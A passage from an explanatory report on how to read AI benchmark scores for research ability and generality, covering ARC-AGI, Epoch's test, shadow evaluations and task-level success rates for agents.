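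The rigour scores may be unreliable, because language models produced at least some of the ratings from the text of the papers alone, and the same study found that running the code exposed mistakes that such reviews had missed. The result on novelty is more convincing because it agrees with the expert reviews and with Epoch's test, which used a measured score rather than a reviewer's judgement. However, the agents in the blind study tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, so they may have been capable of more original work than they attempted.

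### What to infer from high and low scores

If the test is sound, a high score shows that a system can do tasks of that kind with the preparation and software it had. How much more we can conclude depends on what was new about the tasks. A system that solves 90% of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles will probably solve most other puzzles built the same way, whether it is a general model or a specialised contest entry. We would have to test both on other kinds of tasks to claim that the general model is more general.

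A high score on a new format supports a claim of broader ability only if the developer trained the system before the format became public. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of generality than the same score would have been in March. It still shows that Astra can learn new games of that type efficiently, which is a substantial ability.

Solving a problem whose solution the system hasn't seen would be stronger evidence that it can do original work, because it couldn't have copied the answer. But one success could be luck, especially if the developer made many attempts and reported only the best. Success at research with a clear score also wouldn't show that the system can do research without one, since agents have done much worse at that kind of research.

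Low scores are harder to interpret because they can have many causes. An agent may lack the ability, or it may have lost its memory between moves, stopped too early or used its budget badly.

A low score is stronger evidence of limited ability when the testers have tried to rule out other causes. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had money left and received an extra day, but still failed to produce acceptable papers. In Epoch's test, even models that knew about the human discovery did not match it. These results are good evidence that the systems tested could not reliably do such research on their own. They don't show that later models will also fail, or that the tested systems can't give valuable help with parts of the work.

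Ability also varies within AI research. At OpenAI in October, agents working alone had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. An average of the three would depend on how many tasks of each kind the test included, so a leaderboard that aims to measure generality should publish a separate score for each kind. It should also publish the date when each task format became public, so that readers can see which models' developers had time to prepare.
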